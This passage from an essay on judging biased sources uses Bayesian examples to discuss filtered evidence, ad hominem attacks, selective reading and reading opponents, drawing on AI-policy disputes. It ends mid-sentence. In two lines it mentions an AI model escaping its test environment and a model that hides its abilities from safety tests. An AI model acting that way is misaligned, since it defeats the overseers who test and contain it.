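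Readers also have to trust authors who report evidence nobody else can see, such as the results of a company's internal tests. Hahn, Harris and Corner argue in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that Bayesian probability can account for the source's reliability, which traditional ways of evaluating arguments leave out. Suppose one test detects a real danger 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, while a weaker test detects it 60% of the time and raises a false alarm 30% of the time. A reader who fully trusts the company and starts out 50% sure that the danger is real should become 90% sure if the company reports a positive result on the better test, but only 67% sure if it reports one on the weaker test.

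If the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the company would have reported a positive result whatever happened, these figures fall to 63% and 55%. The better test adds 23 percentage points when the reader trusts the company, but only 8 when the reader has this doubt. A company that people distrust therefore has less to gain from doing good research.

### True facts, chosen to mislead

An author can also mislead readers without writing anything false. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Fake News!*, give the example of someone who says that *The Lancet*, a respected medical journal, published an article linking vaccines to autism. It did, but the journal retracted the article in 2010, and hundreds of later studies failed to find the link. A worried parent who has heard only about the article may sincerely repeat the claim, but the parent's honesty doesn't protect the next listener from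 being misled by what someone else left out.

Facts chosen in this way are called filtered evidence. Suppose researchers have done ten independent studies of whether testing laws prevent accidents. Each study has a two-thirds chance of a favorable result if the laws work and a one-third chance if they don't. Each favorable result therefore doubles the odds that the laws work, and each unfavorable one halves them.

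Four of the studies are favorable and six are unfavorable. An advocate accurately describes only the four favorable ones to a reader who starts at even odds. If the reader takes them at face value, the odds double four times, to 16 to 1 in favor, or 94%. With all ten studies, the odds would be 4 to 1 against, or 20%.

What should a reader conclude who sees only the four studies but knows that there are ten? In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky uses a similar example with coin flips to show that the answer depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

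| How the advocate chose the four studies | Odds that the laws work | Reader's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Picked four without looking at the results | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Would report four favorable studies if there were at least four | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| Reported every favorable study and left out the rest | 1 to 4 | 20% |

In the middle case, the reader learns only that at least four of the ten studies were favorable. The chance of that is 98% if the laws work and 44% if they don't, which gives the ratio of 2.2. In the last case, the reader can work out that the other six studies were unfavorable, so leaving them out doesn't change the reader's conclusion. Most readers of a policy essay don't know how many studies there are, so they can't make this correction.

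Yudkowsky also warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome fact. Suppose a supporter of testing laws already knows about the four favorable studies and then hears about the six unfavorable ones from an opponent. The supporter can fairly say that the opponent chose those six, but the supporter now knows about all ten studies and should move from 94% to 20%.

### When opponents bring out the truth

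Courts deal with filtered evidence by hearing from both sides. If the prosecution leaves something out, the defense has a reason to mention it. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers can be almost as good as one honest inquirer, but points out that many questions have more than two sides.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this works. They assumed that the audience can verify what interested parties tell it, so the parties can hide facts but can't invent them. They found that an audience that is knowledgeable and suspicious enough may not need a second party.

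Suppose an AI developer has a safety score from 1 to 10, with every score equally likely, and can publish it or keep it secret. If readers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 5.5, developers with 6 or more will publish. Readers then realize that a silent developer must have 5 or less, which averages 3, so developers with 4 or 5 publish too. This continues until every developer with a score above 1 publishes. Economists call this "unraveling".

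The inference from silence depends on readers knowing that the developer has a score. If there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, it might be silent because it has no score to report. Readers then can't tell silent developers with scores from 1 to 4 from those that never ran the test, and the best estimate of a silent developer's score is about 4.6.

Less suspicious or less knowledgeable readers need competition between the parties, which Milgrom and Roberts found can protect them if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the example of the ten studies, a supporter reports the four favorable ones and an opponent reports the six unfavorable ones. A reader who believes both arrives at the right answer without thinking about their motives.

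But competition is not generally enough to protect such readers if the parties also share interests. Two AI companies that disagree about a testing law may both prefer that nobody mention a study showing that their products are unreliable. In the race between Bores and Lasher, each side had a reason to expose the other's donors, but neither had much reason to explain the weaknesses of a law that both candidates supported.

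Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) show in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that adding an opponent can even leave the audience worse off if disclosing evidence is costly. Suppose a company has a mildly favorable study and must decide whether to pay to publish it. Readers who hear nothing will think worse of the company's case than the study justifies. If the company expects someone else's evidence to correct that impression on average, it has less reason to pay. The other party may hold back for the same reason, and the audience can lose more from both parties' silence than it gains from having a second source.

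The effect reverses if hiding evidence costs more than disclosing it. Each party then discloses more when the other does, so an extra source always helps the audience. Kartik and colleagues mention that American regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims. SB 53's disclosure rules and whistleblower protections could have a similar effect on AI companies.

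People in political disputes also say things that aren't true. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, models two fully informed opponents who can misreport the facts but lose more the further they distort them. In the most plausible outcome, each sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. When their reports conflict, the audience knows that at least one of them is exaggerating but can't always work out the truth, so their competition reveals only part of it.

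Arguments about the text of SB 53 are closer to Milgrom and Roberts's model, since it is hard to misstate the bill for long when opponents can quote it. Vaccari's model fits better when the argument is about a company's motives, which are easy to exaggerate because hardly anyone outside the company can check them.

### When a personal attack is relevant

*Bad logic, but good statistics* (2011) sums up the Bayesian view of personal attacks in its title. An unreliable speaker can be right, so "this person is unreliable, therefore the claim is false" is bad logic. But claims by unreliable people are more often false, so readers can reasonably base their first judgment of a claim on the speaker's reliability, and should revise it as they get better evidence.

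A personal attack usually removes support for a claim without providing evidence against it. Suppose a reader is 80% confident in a claim because the careful expert from the first example endorsed it, and a critic then shows that this expert is really the advocate. The reader's confidence should fall to 51%, because the advocate's endorsement is very weak evidence. It shouldn't fall to 20%, because the advocate's job is not a reason to think the claim is false.

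Aikin argues that a personal attack is relevant to testimony if it casts doubt on the speaker's competence, sincerity or fairness, since those are the reasons to trust an authority. A speaker's character can also matter when the speaker gives an argument. A long chain of technical reasoning may contain a gap that the reader can't see, or the speaker may have left out evidence that would defeat the conclusion. Someone who would gain from a policy whether or not it works may also accept weaker evidence for it than the people whose lives depend on it would.

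Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote widely on fallacies, treated the ad hominem as a weak but sometimes reasonable argument. On his account, a critic should have good evidence for the accusation, and the accused person's character should matter to the kind of discussion. The critic should also conclude only that the person deserves less trust, not that their claim is false.

The kind of discussion matters because people expect different things from a speaker in each. A lawyer may question a witness's honesty because the jury has to rely on the witness's word. In a negotiation, complaining that the other side is pursuing its own interests is pointless because everyone already knows that. Bias is a fair objection to someone who claims to be weighing the evidence impartially but would never accept a conclusion that hurt their side.

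Sacks's charge of regulatory capture was relevant to anything Clark asked people to take on trust about Anthropic's AI systems. But even if the charge were true, it wouldn't have shown that SB 53 was a bad law. By contrast, the critics who called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" were making a claim about the company itself, so its broken commitments were direct evidence for that claim.

A speaker's past predictions can also be relevant. The post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a "fast takeoff", in which AI quickly becomes far more capable than people, because the arguments for it still had significant gaps. Unlike a joke about Harry Potter, this is a good reason for readers who can't check Yudkowsky's reasoning to be careful with his estimates. But judging a track record can require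 checking the arguments too. After readers commented, the post's author accepted that another of Yudkowsky's arguments could be interpreted more favorably.

Hypocrisy is harder to judge. Oaksford and Hahn (2013) contrast a relevant attack on a dishonest seller of investments with an irrelevant attack on a doctor who smokes. The buyer depends on the seller's honesty, but the doctor's smoking is no evidence that cigarettes are harmless.

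Is Anthropic more like the seller or the doctor when it warns about AI while building it? Its conduct would be evidence of insincerity if people who truly feared AI would refuse to build it, but they might build it if they expected others to do so less safely. Even if the conduct showed that the company's leaders were insincere, their warnings would only be worthless as testimony, and AI could still be dangerous.

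### Explaining an error before showing that there is one

In a 1941 essay, C. S. Lewis used "Bulverism" to mean assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. Its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, discovers the method at age five, when he hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third and his mother reply that he says so only because he is a man.

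Lewis also imagines a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects him of wishful thinking can find out whether he is wrong only by checking the sums. The man's wishes may explain a mistake if there is one, but they don't matter if the sums are right.

Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" is Bulverism if it is meant to show that AI isn't dangerous. It explains why Americans fear AI, but people can be paid to warn of a real danger. Critics of the industry do the same when they answer an argument against testing laws by listing the writer's investments.

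Such explanations are more useful when the belief itself is the evidence. If a reader believes that AI is dangerous because many researchers say so, it matters why they say so. Suppose a donor gives grants to 30 researchers who warn about AI. If the grants changed their opinions, those opinions are weak evidence. If the donor chose researchers who were already worried, each opinion is as good evidence as before, but the number of warnings is filtered evidence, because the donor didn't fund anyone who disagreed. To distinguish these cases, someone would have to find out what the researchers thought before they got the money, which a list of grants doesn't show.

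### Do people weigh personal attacks sensibly?

People seem able to weigh at least some personal attacks correctly. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, studied the argument that an idea is bad because Hitler supported it. Here, unlike in most personal attacks, a person's support is used as evidence against the idea. By Bayes' rule, Hitler's support is evidence against an idea only if he was more likely to support bad ideas of that kind than good ones. Someone who starts at even odds, and thinks he would have supported 60% of the bad ideas and 20% of the good ones, should then give the idea a 25% chance of being good.

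In two experiments, Harris and colleagues asked participants for their own probabilities and used these to calculate how convincing the argument should be. In a third, they told participants how frequent the relevant cases were. In all three, participants' ratings of the argument closely matched the Bayesian answer. The match is more impressive because the researchers did not adjust their model to fit the ratings.

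The first two experiments show that people were consistent with their own beliefs, not that those beliefs were accurate. A partisan who thinks the other side's experts would say anything for money could ignore all of them and still be consistent. The third experiment is a better test of accuracy because it supplied the frequencies. But nobody supplies them in an argument about Amodei or Sacks, and readers are much more likely to disagree about those two than about Hitler.

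In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatai and Oaksford (2015) asked whether jurors can ignore evidence of a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to. In their experiment, how much an attack changed people's beliefs depended on how relevant it was as evidence. By that standard, the participants in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues had good reason to doubt scientists accused of fraud, because they had only the scientists' word to go on.

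Aikin is more worried about what happens when people take sides. When their opponents use insults, people often infer that the opponents have no better arguments and that their own side's case must be strong. This inference can be reasonable, but only if people with good arguments use fewer insults. On social media, insults may attract attention whether or not the person has a good case. If a politician would insult an opponent 60% of the time with a good argument and 70% of the time without one, an insult should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the politician has a good argument only slightly, from 50% to 46%.

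Partisans also tend to think a personal attack is relevant when it hurts someone they disagree with and irrelevant when it hurts someone they like. Aikin compares them to sports fans, who see more fouls by the other team than by their own. Aikin also cites an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology. Those who already had a view became more extreme if they also saw hostile comments. Aikin therefore recommends avoiding personal attacks, even relevant ones, when other evidence is available.

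## What is the case for leaving biased sources unread?

Selective reading is a deliberate policy of leaving some sources unread because of who produces them. The best arguments for leaving a source unread apply when the source is unreliable or when readers can't judge the subject. But a partisan source may be reliable, and its readers may be able to judge the subject. Readers can also discount a biased source, which means reading it but giving its claims less weight. Anyone who defends selective reading therefore has to explain why discounting isn't enough.

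### Readers who can't tell good arguments from bad ones

The philosopher Neil Levy argued in *Open-Mindedness and the Duty to Gather Evidence* (2006) that people sometimes shouldn't read the case against what they believe. An early draft had the subtitle "Reflections Upon Not Reading the Volokh Conspiracy", after a blog by mostly conservative and libertarian law professors. Levy's argument has these premises:

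- People have to take most of what they know on trust, because nobody has time to become an expert in everything.
- Some controversies turn on specialist knowledge, and readers without it can't tell a sound argument from a skillful bad one.
- A skillful bad argument can weaken a well-founded belief, and novices have little to gain from reading it.

Levy defended the draft in the comments under *Don't be Misled* (Brian, 2004), a blog post by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. One of Levy's examples was *The Bell Curve*, a book that uses statistics to argue, among other things, that the benefits of the preschool program Head Start are small and disappear as children grow up. Levy wrote that a supporter of Head Start who can't check the statistics gains "at best, nothing" by reading the book, and at worst loses some of the justification for a belief they had good reason to hold.

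The commenter Rich Puchalsky replied that readers don't need expertise to notice cheating, so they can read widely and drop a book after a few dishonest arguments. But Puchalsky had dropped *The Bell Curve* after "the briefest skim" and withdrew a claim about its contents when two people who had read it objected.

Another comment gave a better example of what a novice can check. An environmental group had warned that a new rule would allow nearly seven times more mercury emissions than current law. Current law would eventually have cut emissions by 90%, and the new rule would cut them by 30%. The group's figure was right, since 70% of emissions would remain instead of 10%, but emissions would still fall. Anyone who understands percentages can see this, though it takes an expert to say how much mercury is safe.

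A more serious objection is that people who can't evaluate the evidence on a subject can't tell whether their own belief about it is well founded. Levy answers that they can rely on experts, but this helps only if they have picked the right ones. Levy's rule is that people should avoid material that conflicts with what they already believe. Millar points out in *Epistemic Obligations of the Laity* that a climate skeptic who followed this rule would not read the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

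Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, recommends resisting carefully built arguments in fields the reader knows little about, rather than leaving them unread. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2019; first posted in 2013) describes his experience of reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit a theory of cosmic disasters. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then the critics did, and then Velikovsky's replies to them did. Alexander got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive and contradicted each other. If five incompatible theories each seem proven, at least four of those impressions are wrong, and the reader learns not to trust such impressions. Alexander still relies on his own reasoning about most other things.

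Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a vaccine is safe, because the experts say so, and then reads an argument that it is unsafe. The reader would find such an argument convincing 70% of the time if the vaccine were unsafe and 60% of the time if it were safe. Being convinced is therefore very weak evidence that the vaccine is unsafe, and should lower the reader's confidence only to 88.5%. If the reader thinks a convincing argument is nine times as likely if the vaccine is unsafe as if it is safe, their confidence will fall to 50%.

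Reading a biased source does harm only when the reader gives its argument too much weight. A reader who weighed it correctly would lose only time, and might learn something. The philosopher Hein Duijf concludes that open-mindedness is often worthwhile even for people who are only mildly competent at judging sources and their claims.

Levy's advice has since moved closer to Alexander's. In *Do your own research!*, Levy (2022) still thinks that laypeople who investigate expert subjects risk losing knowledge, but accepts that they can gain understanding. Levy advises them to explore the evidence "dogmatically", without expecting to confirm or refute the experts. This is advice on how to read a source, so it no longer supports leaving one unread. That conclusion would now need evidence that people can't read a bad argument without giving it too much weight.

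### Does reading falsehoods do lasting harm?

Boyd Millar, a philosopher at Washington University in St. Louis, argues that laypeople should avoid unnecessary contact with material that contradicts a clear scientific consensus, for instance on whether vaccines are safe. Millar reasons that such material is more likely to contain falsehoods, which make laypeople's beliefs less accurate in ways they can neither prevent nor fully correct, and that they can learn most of the truths in it elsewhere. Millar makes an exception for experts, because their knowledge protects them.

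This rule doesn't depend on what the reader believes, so the climate skeptic would have to give up skeptical articles and could read the panel's reports. Millar (2024), in *Epistemic obligations and free speech*, extends the rule to all misinformation, meaning claims that publicly available evidence can show to be false.

Millar relies on several kinds of psychological experiment:

- **Labels:** Pantazi and colleagues gave people statements about a crime and told them that some came from unrelated crime reports. People tended to misremember those statements as true, and judged the criminal more harshly when they made the crime sound worse.
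- **Repetition:** Henkel and Mattson had people read statements three times over two weeks after warning them that the source was unreliable. People still judged the statements probably or certainly true almost 70% of the time.
- **Cancellation:** Van der Linden and colleagues told people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, which made their estimates of the agreement more accurate. Reading afterward that there was no consensus wiped out the gain.
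- **Correction:** Corrections help only in part, and Porter and Wood found in 2019 that many of their benefits were no longer detectable after three days.

These experiments are good evidence that falsehoods can affect people who have reason to doubt them, but weaker evidence that the harm is large or unavoidable. The 70% figure means little unless we know how many people would have believed the same statements after one reading. In another experiment, which Millar describes in *The Information Environment and Blameworthy Beliefs*, people read that Trump would ban television shows that promote "gay activity". A second reading doubled the share who believed it, but only from 5% to 10%.

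Van der Linden's experiment also tested a remedy. People who first read a short warning that some groups try to mislead the public about the consensus kept about a third of the gain, and those who read a detailed warning kept about two-thirds.

Porter and Wood's later study, *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), is even harder to reconcile with Millar's argument. They tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading misinformation raised false beliefs by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale, while fact-checks lowered them by at least 0.59 points. Most of the benefits were still visible more than two weeks later.

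Millar also cites studies in which people largely protected themselves by rating the accuracy of each claim as they read it. He replies that this works only for people who already know which claims are false. That makes the method less useful on technical subjects, but it should work for someone who checks an essay about SB 53 against the text of the law while reading.

Most of this research used single false statements or invented headlines. A partisan essay may instead use true facts chosen to favor one side. Those facts can mislead readers, but they can also fill gaps in what readers know, as CNN did for the Fox News viewers.

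Michel Croce and Tommaso Piazza object that people can repair the harm from social media by also reading newspapers and other traditional news. Millar (2021), in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, answers that corrections repair only part of the harm, and that reputable news outlets spread falsehoods too. These outlets report politicians' false statements because the statements are newsworthy, then balance them with an expert who disagrees.

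This answer makes Millar's rule harder to follow, since it suggests that people who want to avoid falsehoods would have to be wary of reputable newspapers as well. Millar says people ought to avoid social media and search engines, but thinks this is too hard to manage alone and that they should instead work together to restrict the spread of misinformation, for instance by law. The argument therefore supports regulating platforms more than it supports a personal reading policy.

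Millar had earlier said that people must ordinarily pay attention to objections to their beliefs. To follow both rules, readers have to tell a serious objection from misinformation before they read it, and the best sign is usually the source's record. Millar's argument is a good reason to skip a website that keeps publishing easily disproved claims, whichever party it supports, but not to skip an accurate one because it supports the other party.

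### The dogmatism paradox

A different argument for not listening needs no psychology at all. Philosophers usually credit this puzzle, the dogmatism paradox, to Saul Kripke:

1. Ann knows that Tom stole a book.
2. If Tom stole it, any evidence that he didn't is misleading.
3. So Ann knows that any evidence that he didn't steal it is misleading.
4. People should ignore evidence that they know is misleading.
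5. So Ann should ignore any evidence that Tom didn't steal the book.

If this argument worked, anyone who knew something could stop listening to objections to it. Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* explains the standard solution, which comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. He points out that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose Ann sees a recording of Tom in another town at the time of the theft. She may then no longer know that he stole the book. If so, she also no longer knows that the recording is misleading, and Step 4 gives her no reason to ignore it.

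This solves the problem for evidence Ann has already seen, but she might still refuse to watch the recording. Suppose people as sure as Ann of a suspect's guilt are right in 98 cases out of 100. Recordings always clear innocent suspects, but they mistakenly clear 2% of guilty ones. In 100 cases, the recordings will clear the two innocent suspects and about two guilty ones. So when a recording contradicts someone as sure as Ann, it is right about half the time. Ann can't tell from her own confidence which kind of case she is in, so she has good reason to watch.

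Fantl accepts Harman's solution but thinks that people often still know something after hearing an argument against it, even when every step seems compelling and they can't find a flaw. People who see a trick proof that 1 equals 0 still know that it doesn't, even if they never spot the step that divides by zero. Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves have puzzled many people without making them doubt that things move.

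Fantl extends this to controversial subjects. Clever people work hard to produce arguments on every side of a controversy, so laypeople should expect to meet some that they can't answer. Suppose someone is 99% sure of a claim and thinks the chance of meeting an argument against it that they can't answer is 80% if the claim is true and 95% if it is false. Meeting one should lower their confidence only to 98.8%. Fantl thinks people can know that the Holocaust happened without working through the literature that denies it.

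The last step is that people who know an argument is misleading shouldn't be willing to lower their confidence because of it. Fantl adds that people who hear out an opponent when their own minds are closed can be acting dishonestly or lending credibility to a harmful view. So in some cases they shouldn't engage with the argument at all, though in others they may have a duty to, for instance when they can easily correct an error.

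Fantl thinks a lack of expertise can help people keep their knowledge. Someone with no training in statistics shouldn't be surprised to be fooled by a statistical argument, so their failure to find a flaw in it is weak evidence that it is sound. A statistician's failure to find one is stronger evidence. Ballantyne, in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether being an amateur makes it easier to keep knowledge. That depends at least on what the amateur's belief is based on. If it is also based on a statistical argument, the amateur has as much reason to distrust that argument as the one on the other side.

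The obvious danger of this rule is that people who are wrong will think they know and stop listening. Fantl replies that a rule can be true even if people misapply it. "If the gun is loaded, you shouldn't shoot" is true even though people sometimes misjudge whether a gun is loaded. But people can check a gun without firing it, whereas one of the main ways to check a belief is to take objections to it seriously. Fantl admits that, under this rule, someone with strong but misleading evidence would be right to ignore the argument that would correct them.

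The rule also covers less of politics than it may seem to. Fantl claims to know that sexual orientation is morally neutral, but he doesn't claim to know that a particular increase in the minimum wage won't raise unemployment. A prediction that a testing law will prevent accidents or drive out startups is much more like the minimum wage claim. Few people know such things, so few can use Fantl's argument to dismiss the other side.

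### More than anyone can read

Even readers who could judge every argument wouldn't have time to read them all. Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues make this the basis of *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens* (2023). They argue that attention is limited, that much low-quality content hijacks it by provoking curiosity or anger, and that reading such content closely is often a waste of time. People should therefore learn to choose what to ignore. The researchers recommend three methods:

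- Self-nudging means removing temptations, for instance by turning off notifications.
- Lateral reading means leaving an unfamiliar website to find out from other sources whether it is credible.
- "Do not feed the trolls" means not rewarding malicious people with attention.

Lateral reading is the most useful of these for policy arguments. Suppose a reader has three hours to learn about an AI bill and finds twelve essays, each of which takes half an hour to read. Four of them are good. If the reader picks six at random, two will be good on average. The reader could instead spend an hour looking up all twelve authors and the other two hours reading four essays. All four would be good if the check were perfect, but only one or two would be, on average, if it were useless.

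The method therefore depends on what people find when they look someone up, and in AI policy they will often find personal attacks. A search for Anthropic turns up one side accusing it of regulatory capture and the other calling it "not a safe AI company". A reader who skips every accused source will have little left to read. Checking whether an author described earlier bills correctly takes longer but is a much better test.

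Filtering by party is quicker, but it doesn't reliably improve the choice. If six of the twelve essays come from each side and both sides are equally good, a reader who opens only one side's six will still find two good ones, but both will argue for that side. Scarce attention can even be a reason to read an opposing source, since someone who has read nine essays by safety advocates will probably learn little from a tenth.

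Kozyreva and colleagues give a good reason not to feel obliged to read everything, but they don't give a reason to think that an unread essay is wrong. Skipping an essay to save time should not make anyone more confident.

### Paying people to mislead

What people read also affects what others publish. Many websites and platforms earn money from views, and posts that mention the other party tend to spread further. People who open a misleading attack therefore give its author a reason to write another, even if they don't believe it. On this argument, readers can discourage such attacks by ignoring their source.

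One reader makes almost no difference. If a website earns $10 for every 1,000 views, a single visit is worth one cent. But 100,000 visits are worth $1,000, and readers can reasonably ask what would happen if everyone in their position did the same. Readers who share the article have more influence, because even sharing it to mock it puts it in front of their followers.

This is a better argument against sharing and replying than against reading. People can read a senator's speech or a company's comments on a bill privately and without paying anyone. The argument also applies only to misleading or abusive content. Accurate articles in partisan newspapers earn money from clicks too, and readers may want to encourage more of those.

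Refusing to reply also has a downside. Matt McIrvin, commenting on Brian Weatherson's post, pointed out that people may want others to believe true things, not only themselves, and so may have reason to debunk a bad argument in public. Amodei prolonged a public fight by answering Sacks, but he also told readers that SB 53 exempts smaller companies.

### When the experts disagree

Most of these arguments are strongest when readers can rely on an expert consensus. Millar limits the rule for laypeople to scientific subjects where one clearly exists. Experts disagree about how dangerous future AI systems will be and whether testing laws would make them safer.

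Friedman's *Me vs Huemer* lists three ways to form an opinion on a controversial issue: weigh the arguments, find out what the experts think, or conclude that one has too little basis for an opinion. The philosopher Michael Huemer rejects weighing the arguments. Consulting experts gives no clear answer when they are split, and choosing a few of them to trust may amount to choosing a side. Sandman (2017) observes that in controversies where experts form opposing camps, their policy preferences seem largely to determine their views of the facts.

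Even finding the right experts is difficult, because expertise is narrow. Levy notes that a historian who knows the farms and markets of Renaissance Italy may not be able to judge claims about the intellectual life of its cities. Likewise, an engineer who builds AI models may know no more than other well-informed people about how a law will affect startups.

Levy suggests that laypeople do "shallow research", that is, use reliable sources written for non-experts to work out whom to trust. Where experts disagree, those sources should report the range of reasonable views. A reader of AI policy who follows this advice will have to read about both sides, though not necessarily every essay from either.

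The argument from limited competence also applies to friendly sources. Suppose a reader can't tell whether a safety test would detect a model that hides its abilities. If this reader avoids skeptics of testing because they might be persuasive but wrong, the same reason applies to supporters of testing. Someone who reads only the supporters can still be misled, and won't hear from anyone who would point out the supporters' mistakes. If the reader can't judge either side's case, the argument supports being less sure about the test rather than reading only one side.

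## What is the case for reading sources one thinks biased?

A source can be biased and still report true things that a reader's usual sources leave out. In *The Obligation to Diversify One's Sources* (2019), the philosopher Alex Worsnip argues that people therefore have an obligation to get their news from more than one political side. Worsnip calls the habit of getting news only or mainly from one's own side "epistemic partisanship".

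### True reports, skewed picture

Worsnip's argument has four steps:

1. Journalists on every side are prone to motivated reasoning, and they sometimes play down true stories that are inconvenient for their views.
2. People who read only one side therefore get a skewed selection of the evidence, even if every report is true and that side has the right values.
3. They can't reliably correct for this, because they are bad at detecting their own biases and don't know what is missing.
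4. So they should reduce the problem at its source by reading news from different sides.

In the first step, not every choice of stories counts as bias. Editors can't report everything, so they have to decide what matters most. An editor who fears an AI catastrophe may put a model's escape from its test environment on the front page and a story about AI tutors on page ten. Worsnip would not call that biased, even if the editor's priorities were wrong. But it would be biased to leave out a study because it weakens the case for a testing law, for example by showing that safety tests miss most dangers. Whatever an editor's reason for leaving out a story, readers miss it, and they usually can't tell what the reason was.

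Worsnip's examples come from British coverage of Brexit. Right-wing newspapers omitted information that made leaving the European Union look bad. Left-leaning ones put the fall of the pound on their front pages but mostly left its recovery to the business section. The pound fell from $1.47 the day before the 2016 referendum to a low of $1.20 in January 2017, then recovered to $1.43 by April 2018. These examples are one reader's observations rather than a count of stories. Broockman and Kalla provide better evidence of the same pattern. They found that Fox News and CNN each left out news that hurt its own side.

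Worsnip adapts an example from the philosopher Roger White to explain why readers can't simply correct for the slant. A guest at a party asks several economics professors whether interest rates will rise, and they all say yes. But someone at the door had asked every professor the same question and shot those who didn't say yes. The guest should give the agreement little weight if he knows about the shootings, but otherwise he has no reason to doubt it.

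People who read only one newspaper usually know that it selects its stories, but not how strictly. If it runs six favorable stories about a testing law and one unfavorable one, they can't tell from that newspaper alone whether there was one unfavorable story to run or six.

Worsnip thinks nobody can reliably read only unbiased sources, although doing so would avoid the problem. If "unbiased" means neutral between all views, the least biased sources will treat cranks and experts alike. If it means accurate, people will choose their own side's sources, because they think their own beliefs are true. Worsnip prefers to call a source biased when its journalists had bad reasons for what they wrote, but readers can seldom learn what those reasons were.

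### What if one side is more reliable?

Worsnip's argument applies even when one side is more biased than the other. Suppose there are 20 important facts about a testing law, ten favorable and ten unfavorable. A careful newspaper that supports the law reports all ten favorable facts and eight of the unfavorable ones. A careless newspaper that opposes it reports all ten unfavorable facts and only four of the favorable ones.

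The careful newspaper is clearly better, with 18 facts to the careless one's 14. But its readers would still learn two facts from the careless newspaper, both unfavorable to the law.

Worsnip adds that people can't be confident their newspaper leaves nothing out until they have compared it with others, because their impression that it is fair may itself come from bias. Worsnip suggests reading the daily emails of the left-leaning *Guardian* and the right-leaning *Times* for two weeks. Worsnip predicts that readers will find no outright falsehoods in either but will see each play down inconvenient news.

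The philosopher Regina Rini defends trusting one's own side more. Rini argues that people who share our values tend to get moral questions right by our standards, so we see them as more reliable judges. Worsnip replies that a judgment isn't reasonable just because it fits a person's other beliefs. For example, a racist who believes that black people always lie isn't reasonable to distrust them. Shared values also don't show that someone gets the facts right.

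In *Echo Chambers*, Napolitano reports Neil Levy's further argument that people who share our values are less likely to deceive us. That is a reason to believe more of what allies say, but an honest ally may still leave out an awkward fact.

Worsnip's obligation doesn't require people to read every outlet, or any source they have good reason to think is factually unreliable. But Worsnip thinks people overestimate how many of the other side's sources are unreliable. For example, Worsnip is politically opposed to Fox News but rarely finds plain falsehoods on its website, and objects mainly to its opinions and choice of stories. Reading both sides doesn't guarantee better beliefs, since people may wrongly dismiss what they read.

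### Mill on hearing opponents in their own words

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives reasons to listen to opponents even when they have no new facts to offer. Mill was arguing against censorship, but his reasons are also relevant to what people choose to read.

Mill argues that people who refuse to hear an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. People in past ages were sure of many things that later generations found absurd. Mill thinks we are justified in relying on a belief only if others have been free to challenge it and have failed to refute it.

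Mill also argues that people don't understand their own position until they know the case against it: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Someone who can't answer the other side's reasons has no good ground for preferring either opinion. He says people should hear those reasons from someone who believes them and will argue them as persuasively as possible, not only from their own teachers, who present them along with the answers.

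For example, people who know the case against SB 53 only from the law's supporters may think its opponents care only about profit. Sacks himself complained that state regulation was damaging startups. The law's revenue threshold partly answers that complaint, but a small company might still struggle to keep track of many different state laws.

Mill considered the objection that ordinary people could leave difficult arguments to experts. He replied that the experts would then have to know the objections in their most puzzling form, which requires that others be free to publish them. This is a good defense of free speech, but it doesn't show that every reader must study every controversy. It also doesn't answer Levy's worry that novices can't tell a good objection from a bad one that is skillfully argued.

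### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that ideal reasoners can always expect to decide at least as well if they look at free evidence first. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains the proof and traces similar arguments to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose someone has to choose an act *j* without knowing which hypothesis *i* is true. Let P(Hᵢ) be the probability of each hypothesis, Eₖ the possible results of looking, and uᵢⱼ the value of each act if each hypothesis is true. Good proved that:

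Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The left side is the expected value of looking first and then choosing the best act for whatever turns up. The right side is the expected value of choosing one act without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because a person who looks can still choose the act they would have chosen without looking. It is larger only if some result would make them choose differently.

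Suppose a legislator is 60% confident that a testing law would work. Voting for it is worth 10 if it works and −10 if it doesn't, and voting against it is worth 0. Before the vote, the legislator can read an essay by an opponent of the law. A fair opponent is much more likely to present what looks like a serious flaw if the law doesn't work than if it does, while a hack will nearly always present one.

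| What the legislator does | Chance of an apparent flaw if the law works | Chance if it doesn't | Expected value of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | – | – | 2 |
| Reads a fair opponent | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Reads a hack and knows it | 85% | 90% | 2 |
| Reads a hack and thinks the essay is fair | 85% | 90% | 0.5 |

The hack's essay doesn't harm a legislator who knows how little it is worth, because nothing in it would change their vote. But a legislator who takes it at face value would have done better to read nothing.

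Good's theorem depends on several assumptions:

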